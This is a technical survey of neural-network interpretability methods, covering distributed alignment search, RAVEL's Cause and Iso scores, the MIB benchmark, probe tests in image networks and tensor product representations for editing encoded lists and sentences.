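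The search begins with an arbitrary rotation. For each pair of inputs in a training set, the causal model supplies the answer that the network should give after the swap. The search measures how far the network's actual answer is from this one and adjusts the rotation slightly to reduce the difference. It never changes the network's weights. The researcher chooses the layer and the number of dimensions to swap. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduces a later version, Boundless DAS, that learns the number of dimensions along with the rotation. In most uses, the subspaces for the causal model's variables don't fill the whole space. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the remainder as a subspace for activity that has no effect on behavior.

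Geiger and colleagues (2023) tried DAS on a network that judged whether the objects in two pairs were either identical in both pairs or different in both. The correct answer is "true" for (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D), and "false" for (A, B, C, C). Their causal model determined whether the objects within each pair were the same, then compared the two results. DAS found subspaces for these two intermediate results with an interchange intervention accuracy of up to 100%, while the best accuracy with groups of whole neurons was 73%.

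A subspace that passes this test may still have smaller parts. In the addition example, swapping the whole of L1 has the same effect whether it stores the sum x + y or the two numbers side by side. Geiger and colleagues looked for such parts inside the subspaces they had found. In the matching task, they searched for the identity of the first object within the subspace for "the first two objects are the same", and accuracy was about 51%, roughly chance. The network seemed to have stored the relation without the objects. They then did the same with BERT, a language model that they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One subspace in BERT seemed to represent whether one word entailed another, as "dog" entails "mammal", but it was really a pair of word representations, which they could separate with about 97% accuracy.

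### Scoring a swap

Interchange intervention accuracy measures agreement with a causal model's output. To test whether a part is distinct from other parts, it helps to score separately whether the target feature changed and whether the other features stayed the same. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines both scores. Its examples include facts about cities that language models have learned. Suppose a researcher has found a subspace that supposedly represents a city's continent. They take Paris as the base and Tokyo as the source, and swap that subspace. The model should now complete "Paris is in the continent of" with "Asia", but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French".

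- The Cause score is the proportion of swaps after which the target feature has the source's value.
- The Iso score is the proportion of swaps after which another feature keeps the base's value, averaged over all the other features.

Huang and colleagues test only facts that the model gets right without any intervention. Otherwise a wrong answer after a swap might have nothing to do with the swap.

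They also average the two scores into one, which makes methods easier to rank but loses a lot of information. Suppose the source differs from the base in every feature. A swap that does nothing scores 0 on Cause and 1 on Iso, while copying the source's entire activation scores 1 on Cause and 0 on Iso. Both average 0.5, though neither separates one feature from another.

Even a good method may not reach 1 on both scores. A city's country determines its continent, so it makes sense that a network changed to place Paris in Japan would also place it in Asia. Huang and colleagues regard such limits as evidence about how the network organizes knowledge. This resembles Lande's view that constituents are only conditionally independent.

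The scores also work for other ways of dividing up an activation. *SAEBench* (2025) applies them to sparse autoencoders by learning which dictionary entries to copy from Tokyo to Paris. An autoencoder usually can't reconstruct an activation perfectly, so putting the reconstruction back into the network may change its answers even without a swap. DAS avoids this problem because a rotation can be undone exactly.

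### A code with parts and a code without

A swap can distinguish a separable code from a conjunctive one, but a badly chosen source can hide the difference. A small example with objects that are red or blue, and square or circular, illustrates both points.

In the separable code, color and shape lie on two perpendicular axes. Red is 1 and blue is −1 on the color axis, and square is 1 and circle is −1 on the shape axis. Suppose the base is a red square, (1, 1), the source is a blue circle, (−1, −1), and P keeps only the color coordinate. Subtracting the base from the source gives (−2, −2), of which P keeps (−2, 0). Adding this to the base gives (−1, 1), a blue square, so only the color has changed.

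The conjunctive code has one axis each for red square, red circle, blue square and blue circle, in that order. A red square is (1, 0, 0, 0), a blue circle is (0, 0, 0, 1), and later layers read off whichever axis has the highest value. No axis represents color, but a researcher can subtract the average of the blue vectors from the average of the red ones, which gives the direction (1, 1, −1, −1)/2. A linear probe would find color along this direction, since both red objects score 1/2 and both blue ones score −1/2.

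Swapping along the average color direction doesn't work, however. To give the red square a blue object's score, we have to subtract the direction once:

(1, 0, 0, 0) − (1/2, 1/2, −1/2, −1/2) = (1/2, −1/2, 1/2, 1/2)

The result is a three-way tie between red square, blue square and blue circle.

A search procedure such as DAS could try a larger subspace. One candidate is the interaction direction, (1, −1, −1, 1)/2, which separates red squares and blue circles from the other two combinations. With the red square as the base, adding this direction to the swapped subspace has mixed results:

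| Source | Correct result | Swapping color direction | Swapping color and interaction directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| red circle | red square | (1, 0, 0, 0), correct | (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, −1/2), tie |
| blue square | blue square | (1/2, −1/2, 1/2, 1/2), tie | (0, 0, 1, 0), correct |
| blue circle | blue square | (1/2, −1/2, 1/2, 1/2), tie | (1/2, −1/2, 1/2, 1/2), tie |

When the source is a blue square, the larger subspace repairs the swap completely, but copying the entire activation would have worked equally well because the source is already the object we want. When the source is a blue circle, it has the same value along the interaction direction as the red square, so swapping that direction changes nothing and the tie remains. A researcher who used only blue squares as sources would wrongly conclude that the code had a separate part for color.

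The source must therefore differ from the base in the feature that should stay the same, as well as in the feature that should change. (In the "true" or "false" example, (0, 1) and (1, 1) share their second input, so that pair is a weak test on its own. Swapping x from (1, 0) into (0, 1) is a stricter one, and it also leads to the activation for (1, 1).)

No other choice of subspace would give exactly the right vector for every swap in the conjunctive code. Swapping the color of a red circle into a red square should change nothing, so P(red circle − red square) must be zero. Swapping the color of a blue circle into a red circle should produce the blue circle, so P(blue circle − red circle) must be the whole of that difference. Adding these two requirements determines what happens when the blue circle is the source and the red square is the base:

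red square + blue circle − red circle = (1, −1, 0, 1)

But the vector for a blue square is (0, 0, 1, 0). In the separable code, the same sum is (1, 1) + (−1, −1) − (1, −1) = (−1, 1), which is the vector for a blue square. The swap works there because the difference between red and blue is the same for circles as for squares.

### Trying combinations that should be impossible

A researcher can write any numbers into a network, so no combination is impossible in the way that seeing two badly aligned fragments as one contour may be impossible for a person. The researcher can only check whether the later layers process the result as a representation of anything.

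The expected result depends on the proposed rules, even when color and shape have separate positions. In the separable code above, copying the value for circle, −1, into the color position would make the later layers treat the object as blue, because nothing marks the number as a shape. In a code where color and shape vectors are perpendicular, projecting a shape vector onto the color subspace gives zero, so the object would have no color.

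A forbidden combination is unusual by design, so a network might also produce confused output only because the values are unfamiliar. Huang and colleagues observe that most conceivable interventions produce values that no input would cause, so they take replacement values from real inputs. A fairer test would compare the forbidden combination with a permitted one that is equally unfamiliar, such as a color and shape that never occurred together in training. If the network handles only the permitted combination, a rule is a better explanation than unfamiliarity. Carrasco and Seamon similarly matched possible and impossible objects for complexity.

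### Controls

Researchers dispute how much a successful swap with a learned subspace proves, because a flexible enough search may find a subspace that works for the wrong reasons. Several controls help, including some from *Emergence and Function of Abstract Representations in Self-Supervised Transformers* (Ferry, Ching and Kawai, 2023). The researchers trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to fill in missing tiles on a board. The tiles formed objects, and the same tile could appear in several objects. To test whether the network represented which object a missing tile belonged to, they swapped parts of its activation between a board with object A and a board with object B.

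- Compare the chosen subspace with random ones of the same size. Swapping enough of any activation will eventually carry everything across. In two of Ferry and colleagues' experiments, swapping the 10 to 20 units most relevant to the object was enough to make the network fill in the wrong object's tile, while random selections took about 40 of the 64 units on average. When they swapped along learned directions instead of units, a single direction was often enough.
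- Swap in both directions. The network should fill in B's tile on A's board and A's tile on B's board. If only one swap works, the edit may be pushing the network toward an answer that it favors anyway.
- Average the source over many inputs. An activation from object B contains information about a particular tile as well as the object, so a swap might simply hand over the answer. Ferry and colleagues repeated their swaps with an average over many tiles from B. The effect was slightly smaller, but the conclusion stayed the same.
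- Hold some combinations back. A subspace may fit only the examples that the search used. Huang and colleagues reserve a quarter of the cities and other entities for the final test, and in a separate setting they reserve a quarter of the prompts. The accuracies that Geiger and colleagues report for DAS in 2023 come from the training examples, so they leave this possibility open.
- Repeat the search on an untrained network. Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to networks with random weights, which performed at chance on the matching task. In small networks, DAS couldn't raise the interchange intervention accuracy. But accuracy rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input.

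Geiger and colleagues take the results for untrained networks as a sign that DAS can't create entirely new behavior from random structure. That seems right for the small networks, but the larger ones show that a high score may partly reflect the size of the space DAS searches. A researcher should therefore compare a trained network with an untrained one of the same size.

A negative result for a network that ought to fail is also reassuring. Geiger and colleagues (2021) compared two networks on a difficult test of logical inference between sentences. A BERT-based model answered 88% correctly, and swaps showed that it partly followed the tree-like structure of the causal model. A simpler network answered only 46% correctly, and they found no such structure in it.

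### Watching parts vary or changing them

Researchers can also look for independent variation without intervening. Ferry and colleagues trained linear probes to identify the object a tile belonged to, leaving out every tile in one position within the object, then tested the probes on that position. These probes worked perfectly, and probes for position were more than 80% accurate on objects left out of their training.

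Testing a probe in new contexts gives better evidence than an ordinary probe does. In the conjunctive code above, a color probe trained only on squares couldn't distinguish red circles from blue circles, because it would give both a score of zero. If a probe does work in new contexts, that suggests the network represents the feature in much the same way across those contexts.

But like any probe, it can't show that the network uses the feature. Geiger and colleagues (2021) constructed a simple network in which a probe finds information that has no effect on the output. In their addition example, the activations at L1 might correlate with z, so a probe might find z there. But if a swap at L1 always gives the result for x + y alone, the network isn't using L1 as its source for z.

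A swap may fail even if the network uses the information being swapped. In Ferry and colleagues' networks, a probe could identify an object from its visible tiles almost perfectly after the first attention layer, where tiles exchange information. Yet swaps at the missing tile had their strongest effect much later, in the last of the three blocks of layers. When the researchers edited all of an object's tiles at once, swaps at earlier stages became much more effective. With only one tile edited, the network had apparently used the others to restore the object's identity. A successful swap, as He and colleagues point out, shows that changing a component is sufficient to change the behavior, but not that the component is necessary for it.

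## Do the features a network represents vary independently?

A language model that completes "Paris is in the country of" with "France" can usually also give the city's language, continent and time zone. It might store these facts separately, or it might store Paris as a single item from which later layers compute each answer. Huang and colleagues built *RAVEL* to distinguish these possibilities. Its Cause score measures whether an intervention changes the intended feature, and its Iso score measures whether the other features stay the same.

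### Changing a city's country

*RAVEL* covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. The largest group has 3,552 cities, each with a country, language, continent, latitude, longitude and time zone. Huang and colleagues tested Llama2-7B, a language model with 32 layers, on the 800 cities it answered questions about most accurately. Without any intervention, it answered 97% of the questions about these cities correctly. The activation at the last token of the city's name is a vector of 4,096 numbers, and the researchers replaced part of it with the same part from a source sentence about another city. Some source sentences didn't prompt for any fact about the city ("Tokyo is a large city"), so those swaps couldn't carry over an answer the model had already computed.

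They compared eight ways of choosing what to swap. The scores below are averages of Cause and Iso, in percent, over all five kinds of entity:

| Method | What it swaps | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full replacement | the whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | directions of greatest variation that help predict the feature | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | dictionary entries that help predict the feature | 48.6 | 46.8 |
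| Adversarial probe | directions that a linear probe needs to predict the feature | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Neuron mask | a learned selection of neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| DAS | a learned subspace | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multitask neuron mask | neurons, with training to leave other features alone | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| Multitask DAS | a subspace, with the same extra training | 60.1 | 65.6 |

A swap that changed nothing would score about 50, and on new entities the first four methods do no better than that. This kind of swap is also limited. Full replacement has an average score of 40.5, and since Iso can't fall below zero, copying the whole activation transferred the feature at most 81% of the time. Huang and colleagues point out that a model may spread a fact over several tokens or layers, whereas each of their swaps affects one token at one layer.

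Multitask DAS, the best method, differs from ordinary DAS only in its training. Ordinary DAS looks for a subspace that changes the target feature and has no reason to avoid changing anything else. The multitask version also penalizes changes to the other features. For cities outside the training set, the two versions gave these results:

| Feature swapped | DAS: Cause | DAS: Iso | Multitask DAS: Cause | Multitask DAS: Iso |
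|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 86.4 | 67.3 | 69.2 | 92.1 |
| Country | 83.8 | 30.1 | 65.6 | 82.7 |
| Language | 74.0 | 36.3 | 51.7 | 86.4 |
| Latitude | 63.2 | 52.7 | 47.6 | 91.4 |
| Longitude | 56.6 | 50.3 | 46.0 | 93.1 |
| Time zone | 74.0 | 71.0 | 62.4 | 92.9 |

When ordinary DAS changed a city's country, the other facts stayed the same only 30% of the time. The multitask version raised this to 83% but changed the country less often. Much of the apparent entanglement therefore came from the search method rather than the model. The researcher also decides how to balance changing one feature against preserving the others. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) uses multitask DAS to isolate a city's language in a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B. It trains on five pairs that test the language for every pair that tests another feature. A different ratio might well produce a different subspace.

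### Which facts stay together?

The Iso score for a country swap is an average over five other features. If the language changed every time and the other four features never did, Iso would still be 80%, so results for individual pairs of features are more informative. Huang and colleagues found that language and continent could be separated, but that country and language were hard to separate, as were latitude and longitude. All five methods that learned from labeled examples had difficulty with the same pairs, despite having different training objectives. This suggests that the entanglement is in the model, although all five rely on the assumption that a feature occupies a set of neurons or a linear subspace at one token.

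Country and language go together in the world, so it isn't surprising that a model stores them together. Latitude and longitude, by contrast, were included because their values are only weakly related, but both answers are numbers from the same range. Perhaps the subspace that DAS finds encodes something like "the number to output next", which would affect both.

The form of the answer can also make separate features look entangled. With ordinary DAS, swapping the continent changed the time zone 62% of the time. But many of the expected time zones begin with the name of a continent, as in "Asia/Shanghai", so a model that represents the two facts separately could still fail the test because it uses both to write the answer.

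Separability also depends on the layer. In the earliest layers, multitask DAS found no subspace for the country that worked on unseen cities. From layer 8 onward, it could change the country fairly reliably, and between layers 8 and 16 the Iso score rose from about 50% to 80%. Testing only layer 8 would therefore make the country seem much more entangled with other facts than it is at layer 16.

Even at layer 16, a good score doesn't mean that each fact has its own separate subspace. The swaps show that later layers can respond to a change in one fact without responding as if the others had changed, which is possible even if the subspaces overlap. For most features, DAS and its multitask version did best with a subspace of 512 or 2,048 dimensions, and six subspaces of 2,048 dimensions can't fit into a space of 4,096 without overlapping. But multitask DAS also did well with only about 4% of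 the dimensions, which would leave room for all six.

### Facts that identify their owner

*RAVEL* could not separate the features it tested for verbs, which were definition, pronunciation, past tense and third-person singular. On verbs outside the training set, ordinary DAS changed the past tense 92% of the time but preserved the other features only 12% of the time. Multitask DAS preserved the other features 88% of the time but changed the past tense in only about 1% of cases.

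A successful swap would have made the model give "sang" as the past tense of "walk" while still giving "walks" as the singular. There is little reason for a model to have a part that allows this, because it could store the verb's identity and derive both forms from that, as English speakers presumably do with regular verbs. Every verb in the dataset has its own past tense, so the past tense identifies the verb, and replacing one tends to replace the other.

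Linear probes would have been misleading here. They predicted all four features with 100% accuracy in new prompts containing verbs from their training data. A probe can do this by mapping each verb to its label, even if the network doesn't represent the features separately. On new verbs, the probes' accuracy was 3% for the definition and 0% for the other three features. It could hardly have been higher, because the correct label for a new verb was usually missing from the training data.

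The results for Nobel laureates are mixed. In new prompts about laureates from the training set, multitask DAS changed the country of birth 73% of the time, but only 28% of the time for new laureates. A subspace that works mainly for the people it was fitted to looks more like a collection of individual cases than a constituent shared by many representations. The model's representation of gender was more reusable, with a Cause score of 73% for laureates from the training set and 78% for new ones.

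### The same task in newer models

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, applied the country, continent and language tests to Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. In half of their tests, the prompt asks about the swapped feature, so the answer should change. In the other half it asks about another feature, so the answer should stay the same. The following table shows the percentage of correct outcomes at each method's best layer:

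| Feature | Gemma-2: DAS | Gemma-2: neurons | Gemma-2: autoencoder | Llama-3.1: DAS | Llama-3.1: neurons | Llama-3.1: autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 85 | 71 | 72 | 83 | 80 | 72 |
| Country | 67 | 65 | 56 | 64 | 59 | 57 |
| Language | 70 | 58 | 59 | 70 | 64 | 57 |

Mueller and colleagues take these results as general evidence that the features can be disentangled. That seems fair for the continent but generous for the country, because a swap that did nothing would be correct in about half of the tests. A swap that never disturbed another feature would score 67% even if it changed the country in only 34% of the tests that required it.

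Overall, sparse autoencoders did no better than a selection of ordinary neurons. Improving the autoencoders in other ways hasn't necessarily helped either. *C²R* (2026) describes a training method that reduces two common faults, splitting one feature across several dictionary entries and absorbing a general feature into more specific ones. Autoencoders trained this way scored about the same on *RAVEL* as ordinary ones.

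Very high scores need checking too. *HyperDAS* (2025) uses an auxiliary network to automate the search and outperformed multitask DAS on all five kinds of entity at layer 15 of Llama3-8B. One variant reached about 94% by weighting pairs of source and base tokens differently. But the weighting followed no interpretable pattern, and the variant failed entirely when each source token had to replace exactly one base token. The 94% is therefore poor evidence that the variant had found a part of the model's representation. The paper warns that methods like this have an incentive to "hack" the evaluation.

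The score a swap would get by doing nothing varies a lot between tasks. In another *MIB* task, the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The hypothesis is that the model separately represents which name occurs twice and where that name first appeared. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) calculates that doing nothing would be correct 33.3% of the time for the position and 100% of the time for the name. The figure for the name is 100% because changing its representation isn't supposed to alter the answer, so accuracy can't test whether the name has its own part.

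Mueller and colleagues avoid this by measuring how far a swap shifts the model's preference between the two names and comparing that with the shift their causal model predicts. In GPT-2, swapping the entire output of selected attention heads gave a mean squared error of 2.45 for the position and 2.82 for the name. DAS reduced these to 2.20 and 2.08. The lower errors support separate representations, but the improvement for the position is small.

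### Features with no part of their own

Multiple-choice questions gave clearer results. Mueller and colleagues suppose that a model first computes the position of the right option, say the fourth, and then finds the letter there, say D. If the second option is right in the source question, swapping in the source's position should make the model answer the base question with the letter of its second option. Swapping in the source's letter should make the model answer with that letter. At the best layer, DAS was 91% to 100% accurate for the position and 95% to 100% accurate for the letter in three models.

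Some of this independence may arise because the model represents the position and the letter at different layers. Copying the whole activation also transferred the letter almost perfectly at the best layer, and the position with 68% to 99% accuracy, depending on the model. If an activation contains both, copying all of it can't transfer one without the other. So the model may have computed the position but not yet the letter at one layer, and kept mainly the letter at a later one.

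In two-digit addition, the same researchers looked for the part of the model that represents the carried one. Adding 17 and 25 requires a carry because 7 + 5 = 12. If the model represents the carried digit separately, replacing it with the value from 30 + 47, which has no carry, should change the answer from 42 to 32. With DAS, the best layer in Gemma-2 reached only 35%, and Mueller and colleagues describe that model's results as chance. Llama-3.1 reached 65%. The models may add without a separate carrying step. They may also represent the carried digit non-linearly, for example by the length of a vector rather than its position in a subspace, in which case DAS couldn't isolate it.

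A feature can also need more than one dimension without having more than one part. Suppose a network stored the months around a circle, with these coordinates:

| Month | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| January | 1 | 0 |
| April | 0 | 1 |
| July | −1 | 0 |
| October | 0 | −1 |

Copying both coordinates from July to April replaces April with July. Copying only the first gives (−1, 1), which lies outside the circle in a direction halfway between May and June. The pair therefore represents the month as a whole, and neither coordinate has a separate meaning that it could contribute to a new combination. A researcher who only observed activations might mistake the coordinates for two independent features, because their correlation over all twelve months is exactly zero.

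### Shapes, layouts and outlines

Facts about real cities depend on one another, so it is hard to know how much a model should separate them. Researchers can design artificial images whose features are independent. Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, created 18 classes of image by combining three layouts, three shapes and two kinds of outline, and gave each class a made-up name. A "dax", for example, has ovals with clean outlines in a horizontal layout, while a "blick" has rectangles instead of ovals.

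They tested five image networks, three of which other researchers had already trained on large collections of images. A simple linear classifier used each network's final activation to name the class. Lovering and Pavlick drew up four tests based on criteria for concepts that Jerry Fodor had proposed in 1998:

- Grounding: the system should name images correctly when they differ in only one relevant feature. Accuracy was about 98%.
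- Reusable types: a probe that learned to recognize a vertical layout from some classes should recognize it in others. Accuracy was about 75% when the probe had seen only one class for each layout, and higher when it had seen more.
- Modularity: after the researchers remove the layout from an activation, probes should no longer find the layout but should still find the shape and outline. The networks largely passed, though the remaining features sometimes suffered when the probes had learned from few classes.
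- Causality: after the same removal, the classifier should confuse classes that differ only in layout, and no others. All five networks failed.

The grounding test changes the images, and it can't show what happens inside the network. The test for reusable types relies on observed activations. In the modularity test, the researchers change the activation but read it with probes, so the test shows that the information is separable without showing that anything uses it in that form. Only the causality test changes the activation and checks the system's own answer.

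Lovering and Pavlick removed a feature by deleting the direction that best separated its values. Doing this for layout made the layout probe fail, but the classifier still used the layout far more often than chance would predict, so it must have been relying on other directions. When they deleted more directions, accuracy fell for every feature, including the ones they were trying to preserve.

Lovering and Pavlick suggest that a network might represent the features separately and also have a conjunctive representation for a combination such as "oval and horizontal". If the classifier used only the conjunctive representation to name the image, deleting the separate representation of "horizontal" would have little effect. But the failure could also be due to the deletion method, which removes only information that a linear probe can find. They say they can't tell which explanation is right.

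Lovering and Pavlick also looked for evidence in the networks' earlier layers. Probes could detect the separate features at earlier layers than the classes, and for most networks the error rates were close to what you'd expect if the classes were built from the features. But the individual errors didn't match. If a probe mistook an oval for a rectangle, a classifier at the same layer should have misclassified the dax as a blick, but in most networks the two rarely agreed like this until the final layer. Lovering and Pavlick consider this inconclusive, since the probe and the classifier might both have been guessing when the shape was unclear.

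### Objects and positions on a board

Ferry and colleagues give stronger evidence about causes from small transformers they trained to complete boards of tiles, because they replaced features as well as removing them. They swapped which object a missing tile belonged to, and they also edited the network's representation of the tile's position within the object. Both edits affected the network's answer at the same stage, shortly after the last attention layer. The evidence that the two features are independent at that stage is observational, since it comes from probes that worked in new contexts. Swapping the object and checking directly whether the position changed would have been a stronger test.

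They did check for side effects in an experiment on composite objects, each made of four smaller ones. They hid one of the four completely, so the network had to recognize the composite from the other three. Editing a single direction changed which small object each visible tile seemed to belong to. Probes could still read each tile's own identity, but a probe at a later stage could no longer identify the composite.

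In the reverse edit, the researchers replaced each visible tile's activation with the average for its small object. This removed the information about individual tiles, but the later probe could still identify the composite. The probe failed when the averages came from the wrong small objects. The network therefore seems to build its representation of the composite from representations of the smaller objects, and it can do so without information about particular tiles.

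The most direct evidence for independent features comes from a modified network that Ferry and colleagues designed to convert each board into a "sentence" of symbols and then reconstruct the board from the sentence alone. The symbols came from a fixed vocabulary that the network developed during training. The researchers calculated the difference between the sentences for two boards that differed only in their background, then added it to the sentence for a board with another object on it. In their example, the network reconstructed this third board with the same object but the other background.

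They repeated this 500 times, changing the background, the object or the object's position, and the reconstructions were generally accurate. A separable code would give this result, since the difference between two backgrounds should be the same whatever object is present. They also wrote sentences for more than 4,000 boards by combining the average pattern for each background, object and position. Most of these sentences produced the intended board, even though about 15% of their symbols differed from those the network itself would have used.

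These are interventions, and the network's own output shows whether they worked. But the researchers gave the network a limited vocabulary and rewarded it for using few words, which may have encouraged it to develop reusable symbols. The experiment shows that, under those conditions, training can produce features that vary independently. It is weaker evidence about networks without such a vocabulary.

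## Can the representation of a list or sentence be edited one part at a time?

A plain sum of word vectors can't distinguish "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats", so a network that tells them apart must also encode each word's position. To turn one sentence into the other by editing activations, a researcher would need separate vectors for "cats" as the subject and "cats" as the object. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, work out such vectors with a formula from cognitive science that one of them, Paul Smolensky, published in 1990.

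### Adding and subtracting parts

The formula describes a tensor product representation, which turns all the filler-role pairs in a structure into a single vector:

E = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + … + fₙ ⊗ rₙ) + b

Each f is the vector for a filler, and each r is the vector for its role. The symbol ⊗ is the tensor product, which multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. For example, the tensor product of (2, 1) and (1, 3) is a grid with 2 and 6 in the first row and 1 and 3 in the second. The formula adds the grids for all the pairs. W then turns the total into a vector of the size the network uses, and b shifts every result by the same amount. The basic formula has no W or b, but McCoy and colleagues include them because a network might use the same scheme with its axes stretched, rotated or in a different order.

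This example extends one from McCoy and colleagues. Suppose a network encodes pairs of letters. A, B and C have the one-number vectors 1, 2 and 3. The role vector is (1, 0) for the first position and (0, 1) for the second. C in first position is (3, 0) and A in second position is (0, 1), so the code for "CA" is their sum, (3, 1). Anyone who knows the numbers for the letters can read "CA" from this code.

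Now let W have the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and let b be zero. W replaces any vector (x, y) with (2x + y, x + y), so "CA" becomes (7, 4), in which the letters are much harder to recognize. But each pair of a letter and a position still has its own vector:

| Letter | In first position | In second position |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | (1, 1) |
| B | (4, 2) | (2, 2) |
| C | (6, 3) | (3, 3) |

To change "CA" to "BA", we subtract first-position C and add first-position B:

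(7, 4) − (6, 3) + (4, 2) = (5, 3)

This is the code that the formula gives for "BA". Changing one letter changed both numbers. A researcher who expected the first number alone to encode the first letter would have changed only that number and produced the wrong code.

The same arithmetic can move a letter. To change "CA" to "AC", we subtract both of the original pairs and add the two new ones:

(7, 4) − (6, 3) − (1, 1) + (2, 1) + (3, 3) = (5, 4)

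Some philosophers would deny that vectors added together like this are real constituents, but if a network uses such a code, the formula predicts exactly how to edit it.

### Fitting the formula to a trained network

Nobody knows in advance whether a trained network uses a code of this kind, or what its filler and role vectors would be. McCoy and colleagues look for them with a method called DISCOVER, which works as follows:

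1. The researcher states which fillers and roles each input contains.
2. A training procedure adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b until the formula's results are as close as possible to the network's activations.
3. The researcher takes new inputs, calculates their codes with the formula, and feeds these to the rest of the network in place of its own activations.
4. The approximation accuracy is the proportion of these inputs for which the network still gives a completely correct output.

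The researcher's main choice is the role scheme, the set of positions that the fillers can occupy. For the list Q M Z C, five possible schemes assign these roles:

| Letter | Left-to-right | Right-to-left | Bidirectional | Neighbors | Bag-of-words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 1st | 4th from the end | 1st, and 4th from the end | between the start and M | present |
| M | 2nd | 3rd from the end | 2nd, and 3rd from the end | between Q and Z | present |
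| Z | 3rd | 2nd from the end | 3rd, and 2nd from the end | between M and C | present |
| C | 4th | at the end | 4th, and at the end | between Z and the end | present |

In the bag-of-words scheme, every letter has the same role, so the code records which letters are in the list but not their order. The scheme serves as the null hypothesis that the network represents no structure. If a network could reverse lists correctly with this scheme, the success of the other schemes would not be evidence that the network represents positions.

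The formula can also fail with a perfectly sensible scheme, because it allows only certain patterns of activation. If a network uses left-to-right roles, for example, its codes must satisfy this equation:

code(Q M Z) − code(Q S) + code(V S) = code(V M Z)

A network's representations could easily fail to be sums of products, since its layers can compute far more complicated functions. McCoy and colleagues first illustrate the method with ten networks they trained to reverse lists of letters. With bidirectional roles, approximation accuracy was at least 99.98% in every network. Right-to-left roles did almost as well, while left-to-right and bag-of-words roles did poorly. It makes sense for a network that reverses lists to represent how far each letter is from the end.

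A good fit in DISCOVER shows that a role scheme is rich enough to describe the network's code, but the code may be simpler than the scheme. For example, bidirectional roles can reproduce a code that uses only right-to-left positions, because the formula can give the same vector to all roles that differ only in their distance from the start.

### Editing commands

DISCOVER comes from a 2019 study by Thomas McCoy, Tal Linzen, Ewan Dunbar and Paul Smolensky. According to *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (Soulos, McCoy and colleagues, 2019), that study fitted tensor product representations to recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time. The fit was extremely good for networks that performed simple string manipulations.

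Soulos and colleagues applied the method to a harder task, SCAN, in which a network translates commands into sequences of actions. For instance, "jump opposite left" means turn left, turn left, jump. Their network translated 98.5% of new commands correctly. None of the role schemes they wrote by hand gave an approximation accuracy above 44%. They then trained a second network to assign each word one of 50 roles, or a blend of several, and the approximation accuracy rose to 94.8%.

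The researchers also worked out what most of the roles meant. One role occurred only with the word "and". Another occurred only in commands containing "after", and others marked the last word of the part before or after it, where "twice" or "thrice" would appear. They wrote a set of rules that predicted the learned roles exactly for 98.7% of new commands. So a network can use an intelligible scheme that researchers haven't thought of, and a poor fit with hand-written schemes doesn't mean that the network's code has no structure.

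The study introduced constituent surgery, the edit in the "CA" example. The researchers took the network's own vector for "jump opposite left", subtracted the vector for "opposite" in its role, and added the vector for "around" in that role. The network should then alternate left turns with jumps. Much as Harris did, they treated two words as interchangeable if one could grammatically replace the other everywhere. They didn't replace "and" or "after" because doing so would change many of the roles around them.

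One series of edits began with "run left twice after jump opposite right thrice" and replaced five words one at a time, which should give "look right thrice after walk around right thrice". The network produced the right actions after every edit. Accuracy was generally high for long series of edits. This is stronger evidence than a good overall fit, because each replacement had to leave the rest of the command intact, and errors could have accumulated from one edit to the next.

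But Soulos and colleagues found no such structure in four models that other researchers had trained to represent the meaning of English sentences. For one of these, InferSent, the average squared error was 0.000405 with learned roles and 0.000434 with bag-of-words roles, so knowing the positions of the words hardly improved the fit. They point out that a model can do well on the tasks commonly used to train such systems without using word order.

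### Lists of letters

In their 2026 study, McCoy and colleagues ask whether this kind of code is common to different types of network. They trained four types on lists of one to six letters:

- multi-layer perceptrons, which process the whole list at once through a few layers
- recurrent networks
- transformers, which keep a separate vector for each letter
- "bottleneck" transformers, a new variant in which the output stage can read only one vector, so that this vector has to encode the whole list

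The researchers trained ten networks of each type on each of three tasks: copying the list, reversing it, and interleaving it (taking letters alternately from the start and the end). All the networks performed almost perfectly. With bidirectional roles, the average approximation accuracy was above 99% for every network type and task, except for bottleneck transformers that reversed lists, where it was 97.3%. With bag-of-words roles, accuracy was always poor.

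Having more roles, and so more adjustable numbers, does not by itself make a scheme fit better. The scheme based on neighboring letters has 729 roles but always did worse than the bidirectional scheme, which has 21. The left-to-right and right-to-left schemes have the same number of roles, but their accuracy often differed greatly, depending on the task.

The researchers also trained networks to put letters in alphabetical order, which doesn't require remembering the original order. Bag-of-words roles, which ignore order, approximated these networks' representations reasonably well. The networks in the main experiments therefore seem to have represented order because their tasks required it, not because every network that reads a list does so.

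Constituent surgery changed single letters almost perfectly in all the networks that encode the whole list in one vector. (McCoy and colleagues didn't try it on ordinary transformers, where each vector holds one letter and an edit would replace the whole vector.) DISCOVER trains its formula only to reproduce the activations, not to produce edits that work, whereas DAS searches directly for a subspace whose exchange has the desired effect. The edits are therefore a test that the formula could have failed, and their success partly answers the worry that a flexible search may find a subspace that works for the wrong reasons.

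### The period at the end of a sentence

Large language models don't normally gather a sentence into one vector. But each token's vector can draw only on that token and earlier ones, so the final period is the first place where information about the whole sentence is available. McCoy and colleagues studied the vectors for periods in seven models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and GPT-2, at five layers in each. For every layer they trained separate decoders to reconstruct the text from the period's vector alone:

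- The decoders reconstructed every simple sentence, such as "The spy helped the poet", perfectly.
- They typically reconstructed more than 85% of lists of three to five nouns.
- They typically reconstructed more than half of the complex sentences, with every word correct and in the right order.

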